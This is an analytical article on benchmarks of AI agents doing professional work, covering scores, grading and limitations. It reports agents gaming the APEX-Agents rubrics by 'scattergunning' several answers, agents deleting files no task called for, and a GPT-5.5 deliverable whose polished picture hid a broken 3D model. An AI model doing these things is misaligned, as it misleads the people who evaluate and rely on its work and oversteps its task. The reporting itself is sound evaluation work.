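The 3.2-point lead is small. If an agent's scores on individual tasks vary by about 25 points around its average, which is a guess, the standard error of its average over 65 tasks is about 3 points (25 ÷ √65). GPT-5.5 was ahead on business and financial tasks and much cheaper. A full run cost $44 at list prices (about 68 cents per task), compared with $210 ($3.23 per task) for Opus 4.7.

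The trend over time is clearer, because the paper includes Claude models from an eleven-month span, all run in the same scaffold with the same judge. Scores more than doubled over that period, from 21.9% for Opus 4 (May 2025) to 45.9% for Opus 4.7 (April 2026). In between, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 32.3% and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) scored 36.7%.

The best model outside the Claude and GPT families, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored 18.5%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 11.4% and xAI's Grok 4.2 Fast scored 4.4%. These models ran in OpenCode, a scaffold that works with models from many developers, while the top Claude and GPT results came from their makers' own scaffolds. That put the others at some disadvantage, since GPT-5.4 fell from 38.9% in Codex to 34.6% in OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 27.7% in Claude Code to 22.0%. But GPT-5.4 still scored nearly twice as high as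 Qwen in OpenCode, so the scaffold explains only a small part of the gap.

In the paper's results, the choice of model affected scores more than the scaffold did, although the paper claims in a heading that the scaffold matters as much. Among the models run in Claude Code, the strongest scored 30 points higher than the weakest. GPT-5.2 scored 6.7 points lower in OpenClaw than in Codex, while Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in Claude Code (36.7%) and OpenClaw (36.6%). Changing the scaffold made about as much difference as one new model release, which still matters to anyone choosing a product. Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works through a problem before acting, had an effect of similar size. GPT-5.4 scored 7.0 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest.

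Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easy set, which covers the same 35 occupations, and GPT-5.4 finished in 6.4 minutes instead of 16.4. Easy tasks have fewer conflicts and deliverables and require no web search, so it is unclear which difference helped most. Still, the result suggests that people can expect much better output if they gather the right documents and sort out the contradictions before handing over the work. But according to Li and colleagues, sorting out contradictions is the work professionals most want to delegate.

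### Scores by occupation

The overall averages hide large differences between occupations. On the project's website, Li and colleagues break down the results by occupation for 18 models, excluding the two with the highest overall scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66% on data entry and 12% on supply chain management. GPT-5.2 scored 88% on human resources specialists' work and 0% on petroleum engineers' work.

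Such figures are a weak guide to which jobs agents can do because they rest on very few tasks. Fourteen of the 35 occupations have a single task in the main set, twelve have two and nine have three. The 88% comes from one human resources task, on which the newer GPT-5.4 scored 56%. On the Millbrook task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% by passing four of the eight chained rubrics, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, passed only two.

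Patterns that hold across many models are more reliable. Nearly all the stronger models did well at data entry, and none of the 18 scored above 17% on the two supply chain tasks. Broader groups of occupations are also a little safer to compare. Opus 4.7 scored 64.2% on arts and media tasks and 38.8% on management tasks, although these groups have only five and eight tasks, respectively.

With so few tasks, the breakdown of a score can be more informative than the score itself. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each got 20% on the reporter's task, or 12 of 60 points. The task's chained rubrics are worth 6, 8 or 10 points, so if the score comes from a single run, each model must have passed exactly two of the three rubrics worth 6. Those three cover the blood lead figures for each town, the law behind Connecticut's threshold, and the water readings above the federal limits. In that case, neither model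 earned any points for the log of sources or for the comparison of Connecticut with the rest of the country.

Li and colleagues also compared the occupation scores with where researchers and start-ups direct their efforts. Both groups were somewhat more active in occupations where agents did worse, with correlations of −0.15 for research papers and −0.34 for start-ups from Y Combinator. Neither correlation is strong, and each occupation's score is based on one to three tasks.

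### Scores since May

On 9 July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and used JobBench to promote it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the benchmark's creators supplied the result, using OpenCode as the scaffold and a newer judge, Grok 4.3. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives the score as 54.7%, second to Claude Fable 5. A benchmark aggregator lists a later Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, at 75.3%.

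| Date | Model | Score | Scaffold and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 42.7% | Codex, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.9% | Claude Code, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 38.3% | Official leaderboard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | Official leaderboard |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 54.7% | OpenCode, Grok 4.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 57.4% | Not stated |
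| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 75.3% | Not stated |

*JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a news item from ACTION, the research institute that helped fund the benchmark, reports Meta as noting that its model Muse Spark 1.1 "tops" JobBench. The model ranked first among the four in Meta's comparison, which left out Fable 5, but it did not top the whole leaderboard.

The July scores are not directly comparable with those from May. Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives GPT-5.5 38.3% in July, 4.4 points below its score in the May paper. A different scaffold or judge could explain the drop, since GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points just from switching from Codex to OpenCode. If all the July scores come from similar conditions, the rise in the top score from 45.9% to 57.4% understates the progress, because the best model's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 3 points to 19.

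Muse Wonder Full came out on 12 October. Meta's launch announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), describes the new models as state of the art on professional tasks for agents. The 75.3% score is second-hand, and its scaffold and judge are uncertain, but a setup difference as large as those seen so far would change it by only a few points. The best score rose by roughly 30 points in five months.

In May, Li and colleagues wrote that agents "continue to make substantial errors" in complex professional reasoning. The best agents then lost more than half of the available points, but by October the best one lost about a quarter. On the Millbrook task, a quarter of the points is two chained rubrics out of eight. A lawyer could easily repair a memo that only left out the Fourth Circuit and a contrast with another town, but if the agent missed the Commerce Clause argument and the words "with prejudice",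 the clients could sign away their case. The May statement is out of date as a measure of how much agents get wrong, but a lawyer still has to read the settlement letter.

### Solvable tasks and missing comparisons

JobBench keeps a task only if pooled agent runs pass more than 90% of its rubrics. This shows that the criteria are achievable, and in the final benchmark 95.4% of the chained rubrics were passed in at least one run. But the rule also removed any task beyond every agent in the trial, along with badly written tasks. JobBench scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than agents would get on everything professionals would like to delegate. The rule may also have made rapid progress more likely, because nearly every part of every task was within some agent's reach from the start.

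The pooled figure combines several runs, so it doesn't show what a user will receive from one. If one run works out the fines correctly but misses the Commerce Clause argument, and another does the opposite, both rubrics count as passed, but the client gets only one of the memos. Combining the best parts of many attempts would require someone who can tell which parts are right, and that person may not need the agent.

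The paper's results include no score for human professionals, so we can't tell how far 45.9% or 75.3% is from ordinary good work. An experienced lawyer might well write a sound counter-proposal without a tolling agreement and lose an eighth of the points. Someone with the same files and a one-hour limit might do worse than the agents. On GDPval, GPT-5.4's deliverables won or tied 83% of comparisons with professionals' work. The same model got 38.9% on JobBench, which uses different tasks and scores work by points rather than by comparison with a professional's.

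Li and colleagues have also put the benchmark online, and their paper includes four tasks with their complete rubrics. Newer models could therefore see the answers in training, or find them during a task, because agents are allowed to search the web. Any public benchmark has this risk, and it is unknown whether exposure to the answers has raised any of the later scores.

The researchers say JobBench covers only digital, document-heavy work in American occupations, and leaves out physical work, real-time collaboration and long-running projects inside an organisation. They strictly advise against using the results to decide whether AI can replace workers, make professional judgments, or operate without human oversight where the stakes are high, as in law, medicine and finance. Nobody answers the agent's questions in the benchmark, whereas a lawyer in Millbrook could phone Sandra Whitfield and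 ask what price would persuade her to sell.

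## Agents' work compared with paid professionals' work

Unlike JobBench, two other benchmarks compare an agent's deliverable with one that a professional made for the same request, and their results seem to conflict. On OpenAI's GDPval, graders now judge most deliverables from the best agents to be at least as good as the professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety runs with the data company Scale AI, the best agents still fail about four projects in five. In autumn 2025, the same model, GPT-5, had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

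### GDPval's tasks and graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector it takes the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, for a total of 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. These include lawyers, accountants, software developers and editors. They also include registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors, because an occupation counts as digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its O\*NET duties as digital, weighted by importance and frequency. A good score on the nursing tasks therefore reflects performance on nurses' desk work, not patient care.

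OpenAI recruited professionals to write tasks based on the kind of work they had done in their jobs. These professionals had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI keeps 1,100 of them private, and the paper's results come from the 220 public ones. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, but half of the public tasks take five hours or less.

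Other professionals from the same occupation graded the results. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour. For the main results, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A model's win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons that it won or tied.

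The blinding was imperfect, because Claude's deliverables often used the first person and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Graders also often disagreed. Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie, while graders who picked at random would agree about half the time. This much disagreement pulls every score towards the middle, so it probably makes weak agents look better than they are and strong agents look worse.

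### From 47.6% to 83.0%

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the original results, at 47.6%. It did especially well on the look of documents and slides, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 39.0% for GPT-5 (August 2025). By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74%, and GPT-5.4 later reached 83.0%. Graders thus preferred the professional's version in 17% of comparisons with GPT-5.4, down from 52% with Opus 4.1.

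Parity on this measure is above 50%, because ties count in the agent's favour. If two equally good professionals tie in a share t of comparisons, each of them wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

(1 − t) ÷ 2 + t = (1 + t) ÷ 2

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. It was clearly above parity, winning more than twice as often as it lost. With 14% ties, a model that won as often as it lost would score 57%. If Opus 4.1 had a similar share of ties, its 47.6% was about 9 points below parity, further than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

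Some of the rise may come from hindsight. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. But these tasks are too few to explain a rise of 35 points. The company Artificial Analysis also runs a version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. It uses a language model to compare agents only with each other, so its scores don't measure how any agent compares with a professional.

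### Rejected deliverables and severe failures

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the reasons graders gave for preferring the professional's work. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply promised files, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All four sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

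Many of the formatting errors in GPT-5's files were obvious to anyone who opened them. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious faults. The researchers then wrote a prompt that told the model, among other things, to convert its files to images and look at every page before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their output this way rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by five points, but 64% of the PowerPoint files still had egregious faults.

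A deliverable can lose a comparison over anything from a dull slide to a wrong diagnosis. To find out how serious the losses were, the researchers gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to another group of professionals.

| Second opinion on GPT-5's losing deliverables | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Better than the professional's after all | 23% |
| Acceptable but subpar | About 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use | About 26% |
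| Catastrophic if used | About 3% |

"Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29), and at most about 2% were catastrophic. If GPT-5.4's losses were unfit or catastrophic at the same rates, about 5% of its deliverables would be unfit and 0.5% catastrophic. This is a guess, because the paper's ratings cover only GPT-5, and a better model's remaining losses could be milder or worse. A manager who knows only that an agent wins or ties 83% of the time can't tell whether the other 17% need minor edits or would lose the firm a client.

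The second group also looked only at losing deliverables, so it would not have seen a report that beat a colleague's on clarity but contained a dangerous mistake the grader missed.

### The Remote Labor Index's projects and evaluators

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly collected finished jobs instead of commissioning new tasks. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and found a smaller number of projects elsewhere. After filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio production, game development and data analysis. The professionals reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and charging a mean of $633 (median $200) per project.

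Each project contains a brief, the input files and the human deliverable, which in most cases a client had paid for. Evaluators open the agent's version next to the human one and give it one of three ratings:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the human version, or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
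3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3 from a majority of three evaluators. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, evaluators should forgive similar ones in the agent's. They have about 20 minutes per project and can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

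GDPval's graders don't know which deliverable came from a person, but evaluators for the Remote Labor Index do. The latter's training also covers the typical faults of AI work, which may help them find those faults faster. The paper reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The audits are better evidence that the evaluations are reliable. The researchers rechecked every success, and two of them reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no deliverable that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

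### Failures in the first results

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Professionals had charged $1,720 for those six and $143,991 for the whole set. Agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, advertisements and logos, report writing, and interactive charts for the web. For example, Manus made two Halloween advertisements for a recipe business from the client's photos and a discount code.

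To classify the failures, Mazeika and colleagues used evaluators' written comments from roughly 400 evaluations.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files or unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between 3D views |

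The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several problems. A client would notice some of these failures within seconds, so they are annoying but not very dangerous. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still listed the same shares in July 2026, but they describe the agents of 2025. Newer agents fail less often, and their failures can be harder to notice.

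### From 2.5% to 21%

The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.92% | 43 |
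| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 50 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

Sources give two success rates for Fable 5. In early July, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both reported 16.1%. The Decoder explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The leaderboard and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* give the current figure, 15.8%. The earlier rate is consistent with 35 successes out of 218 and the current one with 38 out of 240, so evaluators seem to have judged the remaining 22 projects later and accepted three of them.

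Fable 5 no longer leads. In October 2026, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, ranked Opus 5.5 first, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra in second place. The best rate had risen more than eightfold in a year.

Better models are only part of the reason. In the 2025 tests, agents typically had an hour per project, and producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when a project needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The higher limit is not far below the median freelancer's fee of $200.

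It is hard to say how much each change contributed. More time and software made little difference by themselves, since Brand and Burnham learned that Claude Opus 4.5 already had both when it scored only about 4%. The model matters a great deal, because Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same July setup.

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier agents, then tested it on two new models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. A company that used such a judge to screen agents' design work would accept two to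 three times as much of it as human evaluators did.

### A price quote and an apartment

In one GDPval task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. A prospective client has asked for a quote. The agent receives the request and an Excel sheet of prices, finds the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns an Excel file.

The agent can do all of this by reading text, looking up numbers and writing to cells. It could still fail badly, for example by quoting for equipment that doesn't meet the standards. But the agent and the account manager who receives the file can both reread the request, recalculate the totals and compare each item with the price sheet.

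In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wants new designs for an apartment. The agent receives a scanned property plan in metric units, site photos and some additional measurements. It must produce three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views, a board of materials and a 3D model that other software can open. It must also draw six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, then choose one and draw plans for its lighting, toilet installation, electrical equipment and floor finishes. The agent must also trace the original plan as an accurate digital drawing. The freelancer who did the project reported 22 hours of work.

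All these files have to describe the same rooms. If the agent misplaces a wall when tracing the plan, the furniture may not fit and the sockets may end up behind a cupboard. To check for this, the agent has to look at drawings and move around a 3D model, which agents do much less reliably than rereading a spreadsheet.

GPT-5.5's submission included an attractive picture of the finished bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block without textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work and discovered the problem when a contractor opened the 3D model. Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three agents shown, but the Center for AI Safety judged that its work also fell short of what a client would accept.

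### Why the results differ

Most of the gap comes from the different kinds of work the benchmarks test. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, and its deliverables are usually text or Office files. The Remote Labor Index requires work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening in a web viewer, which favours multimedia. It also excludes content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This is sensible, since a test full of solved projects is little use for measuring progress, but it lowers the agents' score.

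The automation rate is therefore not the share of freelance jobs that agents can do, although The Decoder's headline presents it that way. Suppose, for illustration, that writing made up a fifth of all freelance projects and that agents could do 80% of it. Including writing would then raise Opus 5.5's rate from 21% to about 33%. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix of projects is close to the real freelance market, but their comparison counts Upwork's categories, not the number of jobs in each. They acknowledge that the jobs on Upwork lean more towards software than their projects do.

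Agents are also limited by their software. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux desktops, so agents have to use less capable free alternatives. In the first tests, many agents also depended on a separate video generator, and their videos had its flaws, such as garbled lettering. Agents are getting better at operating ordinary programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes the model as the best in the world at using a computer, and the model completed more than three times as many projects as GPT-5.5 had in July.

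Evidence is mixed on whether project length explains agents' failures. On GDPval, agents' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects, which suggests that length was not the main problem there. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

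Both benchmarks give the agent all the context it needs at the outset, and neither lets it ask questions. This probably makes both scores higher than they would be in an ordinary office. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5's results got worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

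Different standards of acceptance don't seem to explain the rest of the gap. The Remote Labor Index judges whether work would satisfy a paying client, and GDPval compares it with a professional's, but both scores count only work that is at least as good as the professional's. Counting acceptable but weaker work too would raise GPT-5's result on GDPval from 39% to at least 82%, assuming that every deliverable that won or tied was fit for use. Its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index would probably rise much less, given how many of the early deliverables were incomplete or corrupted, so applying this looser standard to both benchmarks could easily widen the gap.

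A graphic designer and an account manager can therefore accept the same results and reach opposite conclusions about agents. For the account manager, the main uncertainty is how bad the occasional deliverable that loses to the professional's will be. The designer can expect most projects to fall short, but some of the work may still be useful. The evaluators' scale has no rating for a deliverable that is worse than the freelancer's but still acceptable, and the evaluators don't estimate how long a professional would need to repair it. For example, Fable 5's version of an engagement ring failed because of crude details such as its rounded prongs, but a jeweller might fix those in less time than it takes to model a ring from scratch.

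## Long tasks in law, finance and simulated workplaces

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give an agent a brief and the files it needs. In an office, an analyst may have to find a figure in one of 160 documents and the rule for calculating it in an email from last month. Several newer tests scatter the material this way and grade the finished result. In late 2026, the best scores on these tests ranged from under 8% to 82%. Much of that spread comes from how the tests' designers chose tasks and defined success.

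### APEX-Agents

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers, built the APEX-Agents benchmark with 256 experts, including former investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Teams of these experts took roles such as partner and analyst and spent five to ten days on a project for a client, played by another expert. In one project, consultants planned a wellness company's expansion into new countries. The emails, spreadsheets and slides from each project became a "world" for the agent to work in. The 33 worlds average 166 files each. The agent can use nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets, but it can't search the web or ask questions.

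The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of annual accounts. In 422 of the 480 tasks the agent only has to send a message, and in the other 58 it creates or edits a file. APEX-Agents therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find and work out the right answer, and is a weaker test of whether it can produce a document fit for a client. The three best agents scored 5 to 7 points lower when they had to produce a file.

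Vidgen and colleagues estimate that the average task would take a professional 1.82 hours, which is probably a little high. Experts who hadn't written the tasks tried 96 of them and took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours for those tasks. They also found minor faults in about one task in ten, and Mercor then corrected these faults across the whole set.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass@1 at 24.0%, but GPT-5.2's 23.0% was too close to separate the two. Flash met none of the criteria in 40.3% of its runs and only some of them in 32.6%, and it ran out of steps in the remaining failures. Agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, although no task called for it. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those runs.

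### From 24.0% to 75.5%

By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page with 75.5%. A month later, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page showed Gemini 4 Argon leading with 82.4%. Both scores come from version 1.1 of the test, which Mercor released on 8 September.

Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, attribute the benchmark's revision to their discovery in early July that some agents were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. For example, a banker modelling the purchase of a company will base the figures on either a median or a mean, but an agent could submit both versions. The rubrics checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere, so the agent would still get credit. Mercor calls this "scattergunning" and removed or withheld the scores of models that did it.

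This was partly a flaw in the tasks, because giving both figures is reasonable when nothing in the files settles which one to use. Mercor's experts therefore audited the tasks three times and added the missing conventions to the emails, spreadsheets and documents in each world. An agent can now always tell which answer is right, but it often has to look beyond the request to do so.

| | Original, January 2026 | Version 1.1, September 2026 |
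|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240 |
| Ambiguous requests | Some | The files settle which answer is right |
| Hedged answers | Could pass | Score zero on that criterion |
| Advice to the agent | Work independently, no questions | Also look for context in the files and messages, and don't hedge |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Limit per attempt | 250 steps | 100 turns and three hours |

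The limits for version 1.1 come from Mercor's instructions for running the test, *APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026). The tighter limit and the penalty for hedging should lower scores, but Bennett and colleagues report that clearer tasks raised scores overall. The rise from 24.0% to 75.5% therefore reflects both better agents and an easier test.

Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, so its results show roughly how much the revision raised scores. On the last leaderboard for the original tasks, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, it scored 65.4% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. It wasn't among the top three in law, so it scored at most 66.5% there and averaged at most 62.5% overall. Mercor says it ranked that leaderboard by the share of criteria met, which is never lower than the share of tasks completed. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 completed 68.6% of the tasks, so the revision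 probably added at least six points.

The revision's true effect may be closer to 20 points. In January, the leading agents' pass@1 was about 15 points below their share of criteria met. With the same gap, Fable 5.1 would have completed about 47% of the original tasks. On that estimate, better agents account for roughly 30 points of the 51-point rise between January and September, and the revision accounts for the rest. January's 24.0% probably understated what agents could do at the time, because some of the failures must have been sensible answers to unclear requests.

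On a sample Mercor labelled by hand, the new judge wrongly failed 8.0% of the criteria that deserved to pass, compared with 5.3% for a judge without special instructions about hedging. If those errors were random, a flawless answer to a task with four criteria would pass only 72% of the time (0.92⁴), and a score of 82.4% would be nearly impossible. The errors must be concentrated in a few tasks or be more common in the sample than in the full benchmark.

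As with JobBench, developers can train on the tasks. In a September guide to training agents, Mercor (2026) notes that all 480 original tasks and their files are public, as is the revised set. Mercor also sells more than 50,000 other tasks by the same network of experts. An agent trained on similar worlds may do better in this test than at a bank that organises its files differently.

### Four attempts at the same task

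Bennett and colleagues also report the share of tasks that agents completed on all four attempts (pass^4). GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4 at 56.3%, or about 135 of the 240 tasks. Fable 5.1's pass^4 was therefore at most 56.3%, although its pass@1 was 68.6%. If both of Fable 5.1's figures come from the same four runs, it must have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for at least 16% of the tasks. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon joined the leaderboard after Mercor published these figures.

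Much of the inconsistency arose because an agent would read the project's messages and find the convention it needed in one run, but not open them in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though every agent was told in its instructions that useful information might be there. Searching was associated with a 29.7% increase in Kimi K3's pass@1 and a 24.3% increase in Fable 5.1's. A manager can often see from an agent's log whether it opened the messages, and has good reason to check the answer more carefully if it didn't.

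### Legal work with nearly every criterion met

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, created the Legal Agent Benchmark. Vals AI, which tests models, runs it on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. The tasks cover areas such as mergers, litigation, real estate, and trusts and estates. The agent works on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without internet access.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives the share of criteria met and the share of tasks resolved, as of 30 October 2026. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, separately check each deliverable against its rubric. A judge counts a task as resolved only if every criterion passes, and the final score is the average of the two judges' results.

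| Model | Tasks resolved | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 96.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 96.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 17.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.4% | 93.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 14.6% | 93.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 93.5% |

Long rubrics can explain a gap this large. If a deliverable passes each of n criteria independently with probability p, its chance of passing all of them is pⁿ. For Gemini 4 Argon, p is 0.963, and pⁿ is 27.1% when n is about 35. For the other seven models, n is between 26 and 37. The real rubrics are probably longer, because failures tend to occur together. An agent that misreads a contract may fail five criteria at once and pass all the others.

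On a task with 35 criteria, Argon would miss between one and two on average, so many of its unresolved tasks may be nearly complete. But the score doesn't distinguish between missing a cross-reference and missing a clause that lets the other side cancel the deal.

The strict score can also rise quickly once an agent meets nearly all the criteria. If Argon met 98% of them instead of 96.3%, the formula would give a resolution rate of 49%, and at 99% it would give 70%. A model that made about half as many mistakes would therefore nearly double its score, and a headline about the jump would overstate the improvement in its legal work.

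Faults in the test have a similarly large effect. Before the current version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to resolve, although this would hardly have lowered the share of criteria met. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had hidden tracked changes from the judges. It warns against comparing the current scores with those on its earlier leaderboard or those from a separate version that Artificial Analysis runs.

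Some of the strongest general models did badly. Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 9.2% of the tasks at a cost of $21.38 each, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 7.1%. MiMo V2.6 Flash, a Chinese model, resolved 13.3% at $0.09 each. Yet GPT-6 Astra had ranked first on the law tasks in the original APEX-Agents. A law firm could easily choose a different agent depending on which leaderboard it used.

### Agents' Last Exam

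*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The researchers turned these into 1,490 test cases in 55 fields. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board, calculate legal fees from a billing register, or analyse lung cancer patients' survival.

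The agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. Scripts compare most results with a reference the agent can't see. Many tasks also have a condition the agent must meet before it gets any points. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however precise the rest is. An agent passes a task only with full marks, but a separate mean score includes partial credit.

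The researchers released about a tenth of the test cases and tested agents on these. They grouped them into three slightly overlapping tiers. The best combination overall was GPT-5.5 in Codex:

| Tier | Tasks | Passed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| All distinct tasks | 152 | 24.0% | Not stated |

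On the hardest tier, no agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks, and the average pass rate was below 1%. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gives earlier figures of 26.2% overall for Codex, 8.6% for Codex on the hardest tier, and an average of 2.6% on that tier. Three successes in 35 tasks would give 8.6%, so the tier seems to have changed, and Codex's drop to zero on it doesn't mean Codex got worse. PYMNTS also applies the 26.2% to all 1,490 assignments, although the agents attempted only the public ones.

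The scores are near zero partly because the researchers define the tier as the tasks that most agents fail. The scores are useful for tracking progress on very difficult work, but they don't measure how often agents fail at an ordinary specialist's job.

Spending more didn't reliably improve results. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% of the tasks and cost about $2,400 across the three tiers, while GPT-5.5 in Codex cost about $570. The choice of model made roughly three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote their own scripts where a specialist would have used a particular program. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents rarely used it.

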